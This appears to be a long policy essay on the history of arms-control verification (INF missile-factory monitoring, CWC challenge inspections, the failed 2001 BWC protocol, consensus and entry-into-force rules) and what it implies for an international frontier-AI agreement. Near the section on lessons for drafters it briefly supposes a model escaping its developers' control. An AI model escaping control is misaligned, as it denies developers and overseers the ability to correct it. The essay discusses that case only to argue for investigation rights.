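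Random selection would work well in a data centre. Inspectors could pick 50 racks out of 1,000, and the operator would not know which ones to clean up. Some of the other rules would defeat the purpose of an inspection, because in a data centre the computers are what inspectors have come to examine. The timetable is also too slow. A state has up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site. In the meantime it has to record the vehicles leaving, and the inspectors watch the exits once they reach the site. These rules make sense for drums of chemicals, but an operator could copy a model over a cable and delete the original in far less than 108 hours.

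The 1987 missile treaty protected secrets by keeping inspectors outside the factories they monitored. From July 1988, up to 30 Americans lived beside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk but could not enter it. The factory had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still made the SS-25, which it permitted. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar railcars, but the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the Americans could weigh and measure railcars and scan the missiles inside. Eight times a year, they could have a canister opened and look in. Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a rocket-motor plant in Utah.

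The arrangement lasted 13 years. In March 1990 the two sides quarrelled over whether the Americans' giant X-ray machine was ready for use, and a missile left the site during the dispute, according to The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*. But the arrangement worked because every missile had to leave by the gate, and inspectors could identify the banned type by the length of a rocket stage, which revealed little else. Inspectors at the gate of a data centre could count chips going in and out, but they would need sensors on the power and network cables to learn anything about the work inside. Nobody has yet found a measurement of that work that is as simple and reveals as little as the length of a rocket stage.

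### Why nobody asks for a challenge inspection

States have never used the CWC's strongest tool, the challenge inspection, even though the accused state cannot easily block one. *The CWC challenge inspection scheme*, an article in the Michigan Journal of International Law, explains that any State Party can request an inspection, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council votes against it.

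Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states do not use such rights against a violator that has a great power as its patron. The patron cannot stop an inspection with a single vote, so accusers presumably fear that it would retaliate in other ways. Even when no patron is involved, the rules discourage requests. A request must include all appropriate information behind the suspicion, which may reveal how the accuser's spies obtained it. And if the host has had several days to prepare and the team finds nothing, the host can say that the inspectors have cleared it. The United States has repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention but has never requested an inspection there.

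States have preferred milder steps. In March 2026 Ukraine (2026) backed several countries that had asked Russia, under the same article of the convention, to explain the alleged poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in prison. Such a request demands little of the accuser, but it does not send inspectors into Russia.

An AI agreement with a similar right would probably have the same problem, especially if the suspect were the United States or China. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore want unusual computing activity to trigger some inspections automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

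### Agreeing not to hide from satellites

The two superpowers avoided many of these difficulties by relying on their own satellites and other sensors, which their treaties called "national technical means". The phrase first appeared in the 1972 treaty on missile defences, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. The parties promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide weapons from them. Coe and Vaynman argue that satellites explain why a proposed missile freeze failed in 1964 and a similar agreement succeeded in 1972. Data exchanges and on-site inspections came later, as UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019) recounts.

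The United States and China could make such a promise about data centres fairly easily, by agreeing not to build them underground, disguise their cooling systems or jam the sensors that monitor them. This would help each side find large sites, but it would reveal little about what the chips were doing. States without good satellites would have to trust what states with them reported, and SIPRI reports that many states have found this highly unsatisfactory.

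### Testing the methods first

Diplomats in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts in July 1976, when a full test ban was still far off, and asked it to design a worldwide system for exchanging earthquake data. Its members came from both Cold War blocs and from neutral countries. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) describes three large trials, in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995 to 2000. In the first, stations mainly sent brief measurements over weather-service channels. By 1991 they could exchange full recordings by satellite, and centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed the data.

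The trials relied mainly on natural earthquakes, so governments could test the system without exposing their weapons programmes. AI researchers could do something similar by training open models on rented chips while teams from several countries tried to detect or disguise the work. Daley wants these tests to run in short cycles and thinks they could begin unofficially. The seismologists' work took two decades, and it could not make governments want a ban.

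### Who inspects, and for how much

Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied who carries out inspections under 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspect each other in 95% of cases, and international organisations supply the inspectors in 4.9%. In treaties with more members, international organisations supply the inspectors for 47.4% of the mechanisms. These organisations use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other.

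They base their recommendation for a new AI inspectorate on these figures. Their practical argument is good, since a hundred states could not easily organise inspections of one another. A neutral body's findings are also harder to dismiss as political. Coe and Vaynman add that such a body could in principle report only whether a state was complying and keep everything else secret, though Iraq's experience with the CIA shows why a state might not believe this.

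The percentages are weaker evidence than they appear. They work out to 3 of 61 mechanisms in two-party treaties and 18 of 38 in the others. The 99 mechanisms are not independent, because several can come from the same treaty and many of the two-party treaties are between Washington and Moscow. They also show what negotiators chose, which may differ from what would have worked best.

Another paper from the same research sprint, *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), tries to measure how strict verification is. It scores 31 agreements on a 100-point scale using six features, including the number of mechanisms, the depth of access and whether inspections start automatically. The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union scored highest, at 58.69, while the BWC scored 18.82. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average. The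 exact ranking means little because the team chose the weights itself, but the danger of the weapons would hardly explain the BWC's low score. Wan and colleagues attribute such exceptions to politics. The superpowers had equal reason and equal ability to insist on strict checks from each other. The team expects AI agreements to start with reporting duties, because deep access to models and training data will be much harder to obtain.

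Any inspectorate would also have to hire people who understand frontier AI. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. A hundred inspectors, about as many as the OPCW has, would cost at least $50 million a year at AI company salaries. Governments could afford that, but they would have to pay inspectors far more than other international civil servants.

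Low pay would also make secrets harder to protect. The OPCW limits its staff to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say this already drives away expertise. An AI inspector who left after seven years would probably find the best-paid jobs at rivals of the companies they had inspected.

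## The biological weapons protocol that failed

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) spent almost seven years negotiating an inspection system for a technology that is cheap, mostly civilian and common in private industry. Inspectors can measure uranium at a nuclear plant, but a vaccine factory may look the same to them whether or not it makes weapons. The negotiations collapsed in July 2001, and the treaty still has no inspectors.

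### A ban that nobody could check

In 1968 Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, because negotiations that also covered chemical weapons were making little progress. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in November 1969, so the United States had little to give up under a ban. A British draft would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate reports that a state had used biological weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union left this out of the matching drafts they submitted in August 1971. Under those drafts, complaints would go to the Security Council, where both countries had a veto.

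The treaty bans biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. This wording covers pathogens that nobody has yet discovered or designed. It also makes a violation depend on what a government intends to do with a culture, which an inspector cannot see.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and other medical products. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the laboratory but had no right to visit it, and the Soviet Union could have vetoed a UN investigation. The West learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director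 of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989.

President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that there had been offensive work at Sverdlovsk. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed that year to visit one another's sites, but Russia never opened its military laboratories and the visits soon stopped. Russian diplomats in Geneva were still defending the meat story later in the 1990s, according to *The BWC Protocol* (Ward 2004), an account by the former deputy head of the American delegation.

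### Twenty-one ways to check a laboratory

At a review conference in 1991, many BWC members wanted to negotiate a verification system. The United States refused, arguing that no international body could verify the treaty, and agreed only to a technical study. The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts (1993), usually called VEREX, carried out the study in four meetings between March 1992 and September 1993 and identified 21 possible verification measures.

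Twelve of the measures could be carried out off-site, including reading scientific publications, tracking equipment sales, collecting declarations, and observing from satellites and aircraft. The nine on-site measures included interviews, audits, samples, lists of key equipment, permanent instruments, and medical examinations of staff. The experts assessed how much each measure would reveal, whether it could tell forbidden work from permitted work, what it would cost, and how it would affect research and trade secrets.

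No measure was good enough alone, but the experts concluded that some would help strengthen the convention. According to a paper from the BWC Special Conference of September 1994, combining on-site and off-site measures could produce useful information. Ward calls the findings vague and inconclusive. That is a little harsh, since the experts had a mandate to assess techniques and left governments to decide how much certainty they needed.

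Most of the 21 measures have an obvious AI counterpart. Inspectors could read research papers, trace chip sales, interview engineers and put meters on power cables. One exception is medical examination, which might show that a worker had been vaccinated against an unusual disease but could not show that an engineer had worked on a forbidden training run.

By 1994 American policy had changed. The Clinton administration also doubted that anyone could fully verify the treaty, but thought greater openness would still deter some violations. The special conference set up the Ad Hoc Group, a negotiating body open to all members. Its mandate, reprinted in Dando and Whitby (2025), called for measures that were reliable, cost-effective and applicable to all relevant facilities. It also covered definitions, which Russia had demanded, and peaceful cooperation, which developing countries had demanded.

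### What the 2001 text would have required

The Ad Hoc Group began work in January 1995. By early 2001 its draft was 343 pages long and full of square brackets marking disagreements. On 30 March the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, replaced it with a compromise of about 210 pages known as the composite text. It would have created an international organisation with four main tools:

| Tool | How it would have worked | What the BWC had without it |
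|---|---|---|
| Declarations | States would have to report their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories, work with listed pathogens and certain production plants | Yearly reports, which many states did not submit |
| Random visits | Up to four people would spend no more than two days at a declared site, with at most seven visits per country each year | Nothing |
| Clarification | Questions about a declaration could lead to talks and then a visit | Nothing specific to declarations |
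| Investigations | Inspectors would go to a suspect facility or the scene of a suspected attack or outbreak | Consultations, or a complaint to the Security Council |

The new US administration reviewed the text but had still not announced a position three months after its release, Brugger reported in *U.S. BWC Protocol Policy Still Unclear With Talks Short on Time*. At a congressional hearing on 10 July, James Leonard, who had led the American delegation when the BWC was negotiated, said that the protocol had clear imperfections but that completing it would make the United States safer. The hearing record is published as *The Biological Weapons Convention* (Mahley, 2001).

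The Ad Hoc Group met again on 23 July. Over the next two days, speakers representing more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states supported the composite text as the basis for a final decision. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that the United States was "unable to support the current text, even with changes", and the negotiations ended within weeks.

### The American reasons and the replies

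The United States explained its decision at length in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (Mahley, 2001). Three British academics who had followed the negotiations closely gave the fullest reply in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001). Pearson had previously run Britain's chemical and biological defence establishment at Porton Down.

Mahley argued that the protocol would be weak at detecting violations. He said that thousands of American sites, perhaps tens of thousands, could be relevant to biological weapons, and that they kept changing. The protocol would list only some of them and send visitors to only some of those. Most visits would take place in countries that nobody suspected. Mahley added that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not give accurate or complete information.

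Pearson and colleagues replied that the text was meant to cover the most relevant sites. Surveys had found 30 to 50 such sites in Canada, 40 in Italy and 50 in the five Nordic countries together. They also accused Washington of comparing the protocol with perfect detection, when the real alternative was a treaty with no visits. A government that cheated at a declared site could never be sure that visitors would miss the violation.

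Their own figures suggest that random visits would have been a weak deterrent. Pearson and colleagues assumed 2,500 declared sites worldwide, of which visitors would see 3.6%, or 90, each year. If every site were equally likely to be chosen, the chance that a particular one received a visit within ten years would be:

1 − (1 − 0.036)^10 ≈ 31%

Even then, its managers could hide the evidence, or the government could do the work at an undeclared site. But Mahley's complaint about randomness does not apply to investigations, which would have gone to places already under suspicion.

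Mahley argued that even innocent-looking details could reveal trade secrets to a competitor. The size of a plant might reveal a company's expected sales, and the layout of its equipment might show how it kept costs down. A company that hid these details to protect itself might then face false accusations.

Pearson and colleagues answered that seven short visits a year were trivial compared with the 22,000 inspections the US Food and Drug Administration carried out. Governments had also reported 11 practice visits to factories and laboratories between 1996 and 2000, which suggested that the risk to secrets was minimal. Mahley had told Congress in September 2000 that chemical weapons inspections had not compromised American secrets, and that he was confident biological sites could be protected equally well.

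Comparing the protocol's visits with Food and Drug Administration inspections helps in judging the burden on companies, but FDA inspectors work for the American government, while the protocol's visitors could have come from a competitor's country. The practice visits are better evidence, though the hosts had volunteered and the visitors had no reason to steal anything.

The United States had the largest declared biodefence programme and feared that full declarations would expose its weaknesses. But narrower declarations would have left places where other states could hide offensive work.

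Pearson and colleagues pointed out that the text protected defensive research and did not require anyone to reveal vulnerabilities. Other states with biodefence programmes had accepted it. They added that the United States was complaining about gaps after asking for exemptions for its own smaller biodefence sites. The criticism was fair, but the underlying problem was real. In September 2001 the press revealed that American officials had secretly built a small germ plant from commercially available equipment to see whether terrorists could do it. The project was meant to be defensive, but inspectors who found such a plant in another country would have had good reason for alarm.

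**Export controls.** The United States and its allies coordinate their export controls on biological equipment through the Australia Group, an informal body. Mahley objected that some delegations wanted to abolish such arrangements in return for accepting the protocol. Pearson and colleagues replied that the composite text would not abolish them. The text required states to regulate transfers of dangerous agents and equipment.

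They were right about the text, but it was not yet final. Ward reports that Iran said there would be no protocol until the dispute over transfers was settled. China, India, Iran and Pakistan were the main architects of earlier proposals that would have obliged suppliers to sell if the buyer promised peaceful use. A supplier that refused might have had to show an international panel its intelligence about the buyer.

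### Was it the technology or the politics?

Vaynman and Volpe argue that failures of this kind depend on how easily an outsider can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy. Arms control is hardest when the uses look alike and the technology is widespread, because checking compliance then exposes many legitimate secrets. Biotechnology fits this description very well. Ward notes that equipment in a single room could make enough of an agent for a devastating attack. A government would not need a stockpile, since it could take over a legitimate factory and grow a starter culture into a large quantity within days.

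Ward nevertheless puts most of the blame on politics. Russia wanted the protocol to define terms such as "biological weapon" and to set the quantities of pathogens a laboratory could hold without suspicion. Ward believes Russia was trying to protect a continuing programme of its own. A Canadian delegate asked sarcastically whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty because it did not know what the words meant. Russia also proposed to exclude evidence from defectors, who had been the main source of information about its own programme.

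Ward thinks the negotiations would have failed even without the American rejection. Russia and China wanted to remove investigations of suspicious outbreaks, and Pakistan wanted a right to refuse inspections on grounds of national security. On 4 May 2001 a group including China, Iran and Pakistan asked to return to the old bracketed draft. The support expressed in July therefore meant less than it might seem, because a state could accept the composite text as a basis for talks and still demand changes. But Ward was defending his own delegation, and nobody can know which demands those states would have dropped. By his account, China and some developing countries had been similarly obstructive at the end of the chemical weapons and nuclear test-ban negotiations, and then settled for concessions.

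The chemical treaty is the best argument for the technological explanation, since many of the same governments agreed on inspections for chemical weapons. But the difficulty of inspecting biology doesn't explain why Britain and Germany, which had large pharmaceutical industries, accepted visits that the United States refused, or why American policy changed. The United States opposed negotiations in 1991, supported them in 1994 and rejected their result in 2001, although biology was hard to inspect throughout.

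The most convincing account combines the two, as Daley does. The technology ruled out strong verification on acceptable terms. Supporters could promise only somewhat more openness, and a sceptical government could easily decide that this was not worth the risk. A better text might have resolved some of the American objections, but probably not the main one.

### Where AI resembles biology

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Frontier AI |
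|---|---|---|---|
| Visible equipment | Reactors and enrichment plants are usually large, and their material leaves traces | One room of ordinary equipment may be enough | Large training sites are visible, but small clusters are not |
| Civil use | Important, but limited to a few industries | Medicine, food, farming and research | Almost every industry |
| Private ownership | Governments own or tightly license most sites | Companies and universities own much of the equipment | Companies own most frontier models and data centres |
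| Ease of copying | Nobody can copy plutonium | A small culture can grow into a large one | Anyone with the files can copy a model exactly |

Training a frontier model still has much in common with nuclear work because it depends on large numbers of traceable chips. Daley therefore places frontier computing between missile silos and biology.

Once training is over, AI is much closer to biology, because the finished model is easy to copy and most of its uses are harmless. The same model can help a student understand a virus and help someone else make it more dangerous. An inspector would need to know what the user intended, which has long been a difficulty for the BWC.

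As with biological weapons, a government would also not need a stockpile to violate limits on AI. It could keep every declared data centre within the rules until it decided to break them, then use the same chips for a forbidden run. Inspectors would have to notice within days or weeks, so an annual declaration would be of little help.

AI is easier to inspect than biology in one respect, because inspectors could visit a large share of the sites. If a register listed 200 large data centres, the 90 visits a year that the BWC organisation might have made would cover 45% of them annually, and each site would have about an 83% chance of a visit within three years. This advantage will last only as long as dangerous training needs large sites.

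### What the drafter of an AI treaty could learn

Mahley judged the 2001 text by its chances of catching violators, while Pearson and colleagues said its purpose was to build confidence between members. The same random visit could therefore be a failure to one side and a success to the other. An AI treaty should first say what its inspections are for, including which violations inspectors must be able to find, how quickly and with what probability. Governments might still disagree about the standard, but they would agree on the purpose of the inspections.

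The Russian proposals also show a danger of numerical thresholds. If a laboratory could hold a certain quantity of anthrax without question, it could hide small-scale offensive work below that limit. A compute threshold could have the same effect, since developers might treat everything below it as permitted. An AI treaty could avoid this by banning certain dangerous purposes at any scale and using the threshold only to decide what must be declared. Such a treaty would be harder to enforce but would leave fewer gaps as training became more efficient.

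Negotiators should settle early how a treaty will treat military work. The United States obtained exemptions for biodefence, then cited the remaining risks and gaps as reasons to reject the protocol. Defence ministries will want to test dangerous AI capabilities to protect against them, and outsiders may see this as building a weapon. A separate, limited allowance for such work, with its own inspectors, might be easier to defend than a list of exceptions added at the end.

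Export controls would probably cause as much trouble as they did in 2001. China could reasonably ask why it should accept inspections of its data centres while the United States restricts its access to chips. Drafters could offer to relax the controls gradually for states that comply, or address them in a separate agreement. Leaving the issue until the final months would invite every dissatisfied government to use it as leverage.

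The most valuable part of the 2001 text may have been the right to investigate a suspicious outbreak. With that right, inspectors could have gone to Sverdlovsk in 1979 and compared the victims' addresses with the wind direction, without first searching every Soviet laboratory. An AI treaty could allow similar investigations after a model escaped its developers' control or helped in a serious attack. Investigators would need the right to preserve computer logs immediately, because a developer can erase them far more easily than a government can hide an epidemic.

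The drafter should involve national parliaments before the text is finished. The US Senate had attached 28 conditions to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Mahley cited the difficulty of ratification as another reason to reject the protocol. Pearson and colleagues blamed the executive branch for not engaging Congress earlier. Earlier talks would have shown which compromises would not win votes, though they might not have secured ratification.

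### The American proposal to verify the BWC with AI

In 2001 Mahley promised new American ideas for strengthening the convention. Pearson and colleagues predicted that no multilateral alternative to the protocol would appear in the foreseeable future, and they were right about verification. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* noted after the rejection that the Ad Hoc Group's mandate had no time limit, but the group never resumed its work.

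President Trump unexpectedly revived the subject on 23 September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He blamed reckless experiments abroad for the Covid-19 pandemic, a contested claim, and said that many countries were continuing dangerous research. According to *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a sceptical account on the specialist disarmament blog The Trench, the passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and no policy paper followed.

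Fluegel (2025) reports in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that Russia called the proposal "brilliant". Fluegel, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, doubted that AI could solve the verification problem but valued the change in American attitude. He advised keeping Washington interested by finding other uses for AI in the convention's work, such as helping poorer countries prepare their yearly reports.

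American officials gave more details in Geneva on 15 December 2025. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could:

- help governments collect information for their reports
- flag potentially dangerous research
- monitor supply chains for relevant equipment
- detect an attack early and help identify who was responsible
- improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA

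These are sensible uses, and several resemble the off-site measures that VEREX assessed in the 1990s. But they would mainly help governments carry out the treaty at home. DiNanno said that AI might eventually support verification, but did not explain how. When he returned to verification at the end of his speech, he called for new thinking without mentioning AI. The Trench reports that the speakers avoided questions about how to prepare AI for verification, prove that it worked and keep states' confidence in it. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) also found many points unresolved, though it described DiNanno's presence as a sign of serious political attention.

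The officials did not say whose model would do the checking, what data it would use or whether an accused state could examine it. A model can find suspicious patterns in purchases and publications but cannot establish what a laboratory intends. If an American system flagged an Iranian laboratory, somebody would still have to visit it, and the BWC gives nobody the right to do that.

### Lewis's case against a new agreement

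In August 2026, news that American researchers had used AI to design viruses that attack bacteria led to more calls for an international agreement. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Center for European Policy Analysis, 2026), Lewis calls such demands "disconnected from reality".

Lewis argues that the main powers would first have to see the same danger and agree that it required action. The Cuban missile crisis made American and Soviet leaders share such a fear, but China and Russia seem unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously. Lewis also thinks that each additional participant makes agreement harder, so the UN is a poor place to start and companies should not negotiate as equals with states. China would have to take part, but it might use the talks to slow the United States down. He says that in earlier negotiations on conventional weapons, China proposed thresholds that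 covered American weapons but not its own.

Lewis also argues that biological agents are easy to make but hard to use, because they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker's own side. AI could help someone design a more sophisticated agent without removing those disadvantages. He therefore prefers to ask what existing agreements, including the BWC, still need.

The failure of the Ad Hoc Group supports his warning about large negotiations, since some 55 states brought incompatible aims to it. His history of biological weapons is less reliable. He says nobody has used them except in a salad bar and a subway car, but Japan used them in China during the Second World War, and anthrax letters killed five people in the United States in 2001. The disadvantages he describes may deter a government with an army and a population to protect, but they are less likely to deter a small group that wants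 to kill as many people as possible.

The Biological Weapons Convention became possible without a biological equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis, after Nixon decided that the United States could do without such weapons. Governments might similarly agree that AI should not help anyone make a pathogen, because they would lose little by giving up that use, but they would still have the problem of checking compliance.

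Lewis's description of China also needs some revision after the September 2026 US–China dialogue on AI and the narrow deal on incidents that followed. On 24 September, as Trump met President Xi Jinping, NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* urged the two leaders to begin work on AI and biological weapons immediately. Talks between two governments are much closer to what Lewis thinks feasible than a new treaty for 189 governments.

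## Consensus rules and who must agree

The members of the Biological Weapons Convention decide by consensus, which means a decision passes if no member formally objects. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian diplomat who chairs the working group on strengthening the convention, often describes consensus as a solution nobody likes but everyone can live with, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

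Unanimity is stricter, because every member has to vote in favour. Under majority voting, objectors can lose. A great-power veto lets only certain states block a decision, as the five permanent members can in the Security Council. Suppose that 189 states consider a text, and 150 support it, 38 stay silent and one objects:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Consensus | Fails because of the one objection |
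| Unanimity | Fails, and would fail without the objection because 38 states did not vote in favour |
| Two-thirds majority | Passes |
| Majority with a great-power veto | Passes unless the objector holds a veto |

### One objector among 189

If each of the 189 states has a 1% chance of objecting, and each decides independently, the chance that nobody objects is:

0.99^189 ≈ 15%

For an even chance of agreement, each state's chance of objecting would have to be below 0.37%. The number of states that can block makes a large difference:

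| States that can block | Chance of agreement if each has a 1% chance of objecting | If each has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 81% |
| 5 | 95% | 59% |
| 128 | 28% | Almost zero |
| 189 | 15% | Almost zero |

Governments do not decide independently. Allies often object together, which makes agreement more likely than the table suggests. If all 189 states acted as one bloc, the text would pass 99% of the time. Most governments also dislike objecting alone, and drafters reword a text until most objections are gone. The remaining risk comes from a few states. CBW Events reports that in the BWC working group's recent sessions, most delegations broadly supported the direction of the talks, while Iran and Russia raised objections. Ministers from those two countries met a week before the August 2026 session and agreed to cooperate more closely in several forums, including the BWC.

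Agreement is also impossible when one state insists on a sentence that another refuses to accept, however flexible the other 187 are. This happened at the NPT review conference of May 2026. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted the final document say Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected this and objected that the drafters had dropped a passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the text forward for adoption. He said no state had blocked consensus, because he had realised there was none to block.

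The 2026 NPT review conference was the third in a row to fail. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. In 2026 the drafters cut the text from 13 pages to eight and dropped paragraphs on North Korea's weapons programme and on nuclear safety at Zaporizhzhia, apparently to satisfy Russia, but members still did not reach consensus. The treaty's obligations continue, but its members will not hold another review conference until 2031.

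The NPT conference could have voted, because its rules allow a two-thirds majority to decide after members have exhausted every effort at consensus and a 48-hour delay has passed. By custom, members do not use this rule for final documents. In 1995, however, the treaty required a majority decision on how long it would remain in force. More than 100 states sponsored a Canadian proposal to extend it indefinitely. Everyone knew the proposal would win a vote, which made consensus easier to reach, so the conference adopted the extension without voting.

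### The BWC working group, 2023–2026

After the 2001 protocol collapsed, BWC members did not seriously return to verification until December 2022, when a review conference set up the working group. The group's main results are supposed to be two new bodies, one to review scientific developments and one to promote international cooperation and assistance. On verification, the draft report mostly describes what a further working group would discuss.

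In the colour-coded draft, delegations have formally agreed to the green passages and informally agreed to the yellow ones. By the end of August 2026, 93.5% of the text was green or yellow, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The report was further from completion than that figure suggests, because the remaining passages included some of the hardest questions. Meyer had set several of them aside so that other work could continue. One was whether the new bodies should themselves decide by consensus. Another was how far importing countries could challenge refusals to export biological equipment, a dispute that had also troubled the protocol negotiations.

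Even the green passages are provisional, because if members do not adopt the whole report, no government is bound by the parts it accepted. Informal agreement is even less binding. When the August session opened, Meyer tried to turn the yellow passages green, but a delegation objected to the first one. Other delegations then delayed more passages. Meyer asked why governments sent delegates to informal talks if they would not accept the results.

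Like Russia and Iran, the United States was an obstacle to agreement. It objected to letting donors that are not members of the convention, such as the European Union, pay into a fund for cooperation. Everyone else who spoke on the question at that meeting favoured a wider pool of donors. The United States was also alone in rejecting a compromise on geographical and gender balance among scientific experts.

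Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the process could implode and waste several years of work. Some delegates have started to wonder whether another forum would be better. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 is an obvious candidate, and CBW Events notes that investigations of alleged attacks would fall within its scope. But the protocol bans only the use of biological weapons, so moving there would not help check whether a state was making them.

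The working group opened its last five-day session on 7 December 2026 with the report unfinished. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that Guterres urged members in a video address that day to reach consensus by the end of the week. If they do, the report will go to a review conference in 2027, where a single government could again hold it up.

### Blocking the agenda

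A state can also block a meeting before anyone discusses the substance. The BWC's annual meeting in December 2025, attended by 119 delegations, was supposed to last three days. Russia raised the same procedural objections as in the previous two years. The BWC's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that members could not agree on a programme of work or on the rules of procedure. They dealt only with formalities and closed the meeting the same day. According to CBW Events, about a dozen delegations spoke and none explicitly supported Russia. Governments submitted their planned speeches in writing.

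Talks on autonomous weapons, which can identify and attack targets with little or no human oversight, had similar trouble in November 2026. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where all 128 members must agree. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). After more than ten years of talks, members promised to develop new rules within two years but left open whether these would be binding. Russia had already forced the cancellation of some formal meetings by objecting to the rules of procedure.

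Procedural objections appeal to governments that want to delay a popular measure without publicly opposing it. An AI treaty could prevent much of this delay by letting a simple majority decide agendas and rules of procedure, while still requiring consensus for new obligations.

### How Australia rescued the test ban, and why it is still not in force

States finished negotiating a full ban on nuclear tests in 1996 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus. India blocked the text in August. Australia then took it to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, and the Assembly adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to three, with five abstentions.

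Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* presents Australian diplomats' rescue of the nuclear test ban as a model for AI. Australia had no nuclear weapons, and countries without frontier AI companies could likewise lead the work on verification. The comparison is encouraging about what a middle-sized country can do, but the test-ban treaty is still not in force 30 years later.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not taken effect because 44 states named in it must all ratify it first, or formally agree to be bound. These states had nuclear power or research reactors. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and the US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

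Negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty listed 44 states that must ratify it before it takes effect, so that no state with a nuclear industry could stay out while its rivals accepted a ban. Britain, China and Russia particularly wanted to bind India, Israel and Pakistan. India saw the requirement as an attempt to pressure it into joining, and this was one of its reasons for blocking the text in Geneva. Australia found a way around India's objection, but any of the 44 states, including India, could still keep the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it.

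Other treaties have used less demanding clauses:

| Treaty | Ratifications required | Opened for signature | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 others | 1968 | 1970 |
| BWC | The same three and 19 others | 1972 | 1975 |
| CWC | Any 65 | 1993 | 1997 |
| Test-ban treaty | All 44 named states | 1996 | Not yet |
| Landmine ban | Any 40 | 1997 | 1999 |
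| Nuclear weapons prohibition | Any 50 | 2017 | 2021 |

The CWC's entry-into-force clause put pressure on governments that had not yet ratified. Once 65 states had ratified, the convention would take effect without the rest, who would have no say in setting up the new inspectorate. The United States ratified four days before the convention took effect in April 1997, and Russia followed that November. A state named in the test-ban treaty loses much less by waiting, because the treaty cannot take effect without it.

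The test ban has still achieved a good deal. Its global monitoring network already operates provisionally, with 21 facilities in Australia. North Korea is the only country known to have carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1998. Flatoff and Kimball report that the United States accuses China of conducting a forbidden test in 2020. But members cannot request an on-site inspection to check until the treaty is in force.

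### Can a treaty work without the great powers?

The best argument for consensus is that powerful states are more likely to join a body that cannot outvote them. A treaty without them may not bind any of the states that matter. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped advancing AI, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor might catch up in a couple of years. On these estimates, a useful pause would require at least the United States and China, and nearly every other country would have to join for it to last.

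But great powers have also joined bodies that can outvote them. If the CWC's members cannot reach consensus on a matter of substance, they can decide by a two-thirds majority. In 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, and in 2021 they voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights. Russia opposed both decisions and remained a member. One likely reason is that losing such a vote had limited consequences, since binding UN sanctions would still have needed approval from the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Governments might accept majority decisions on AI standards and findings for the same reason, even if they insisted on a veto over penalties.

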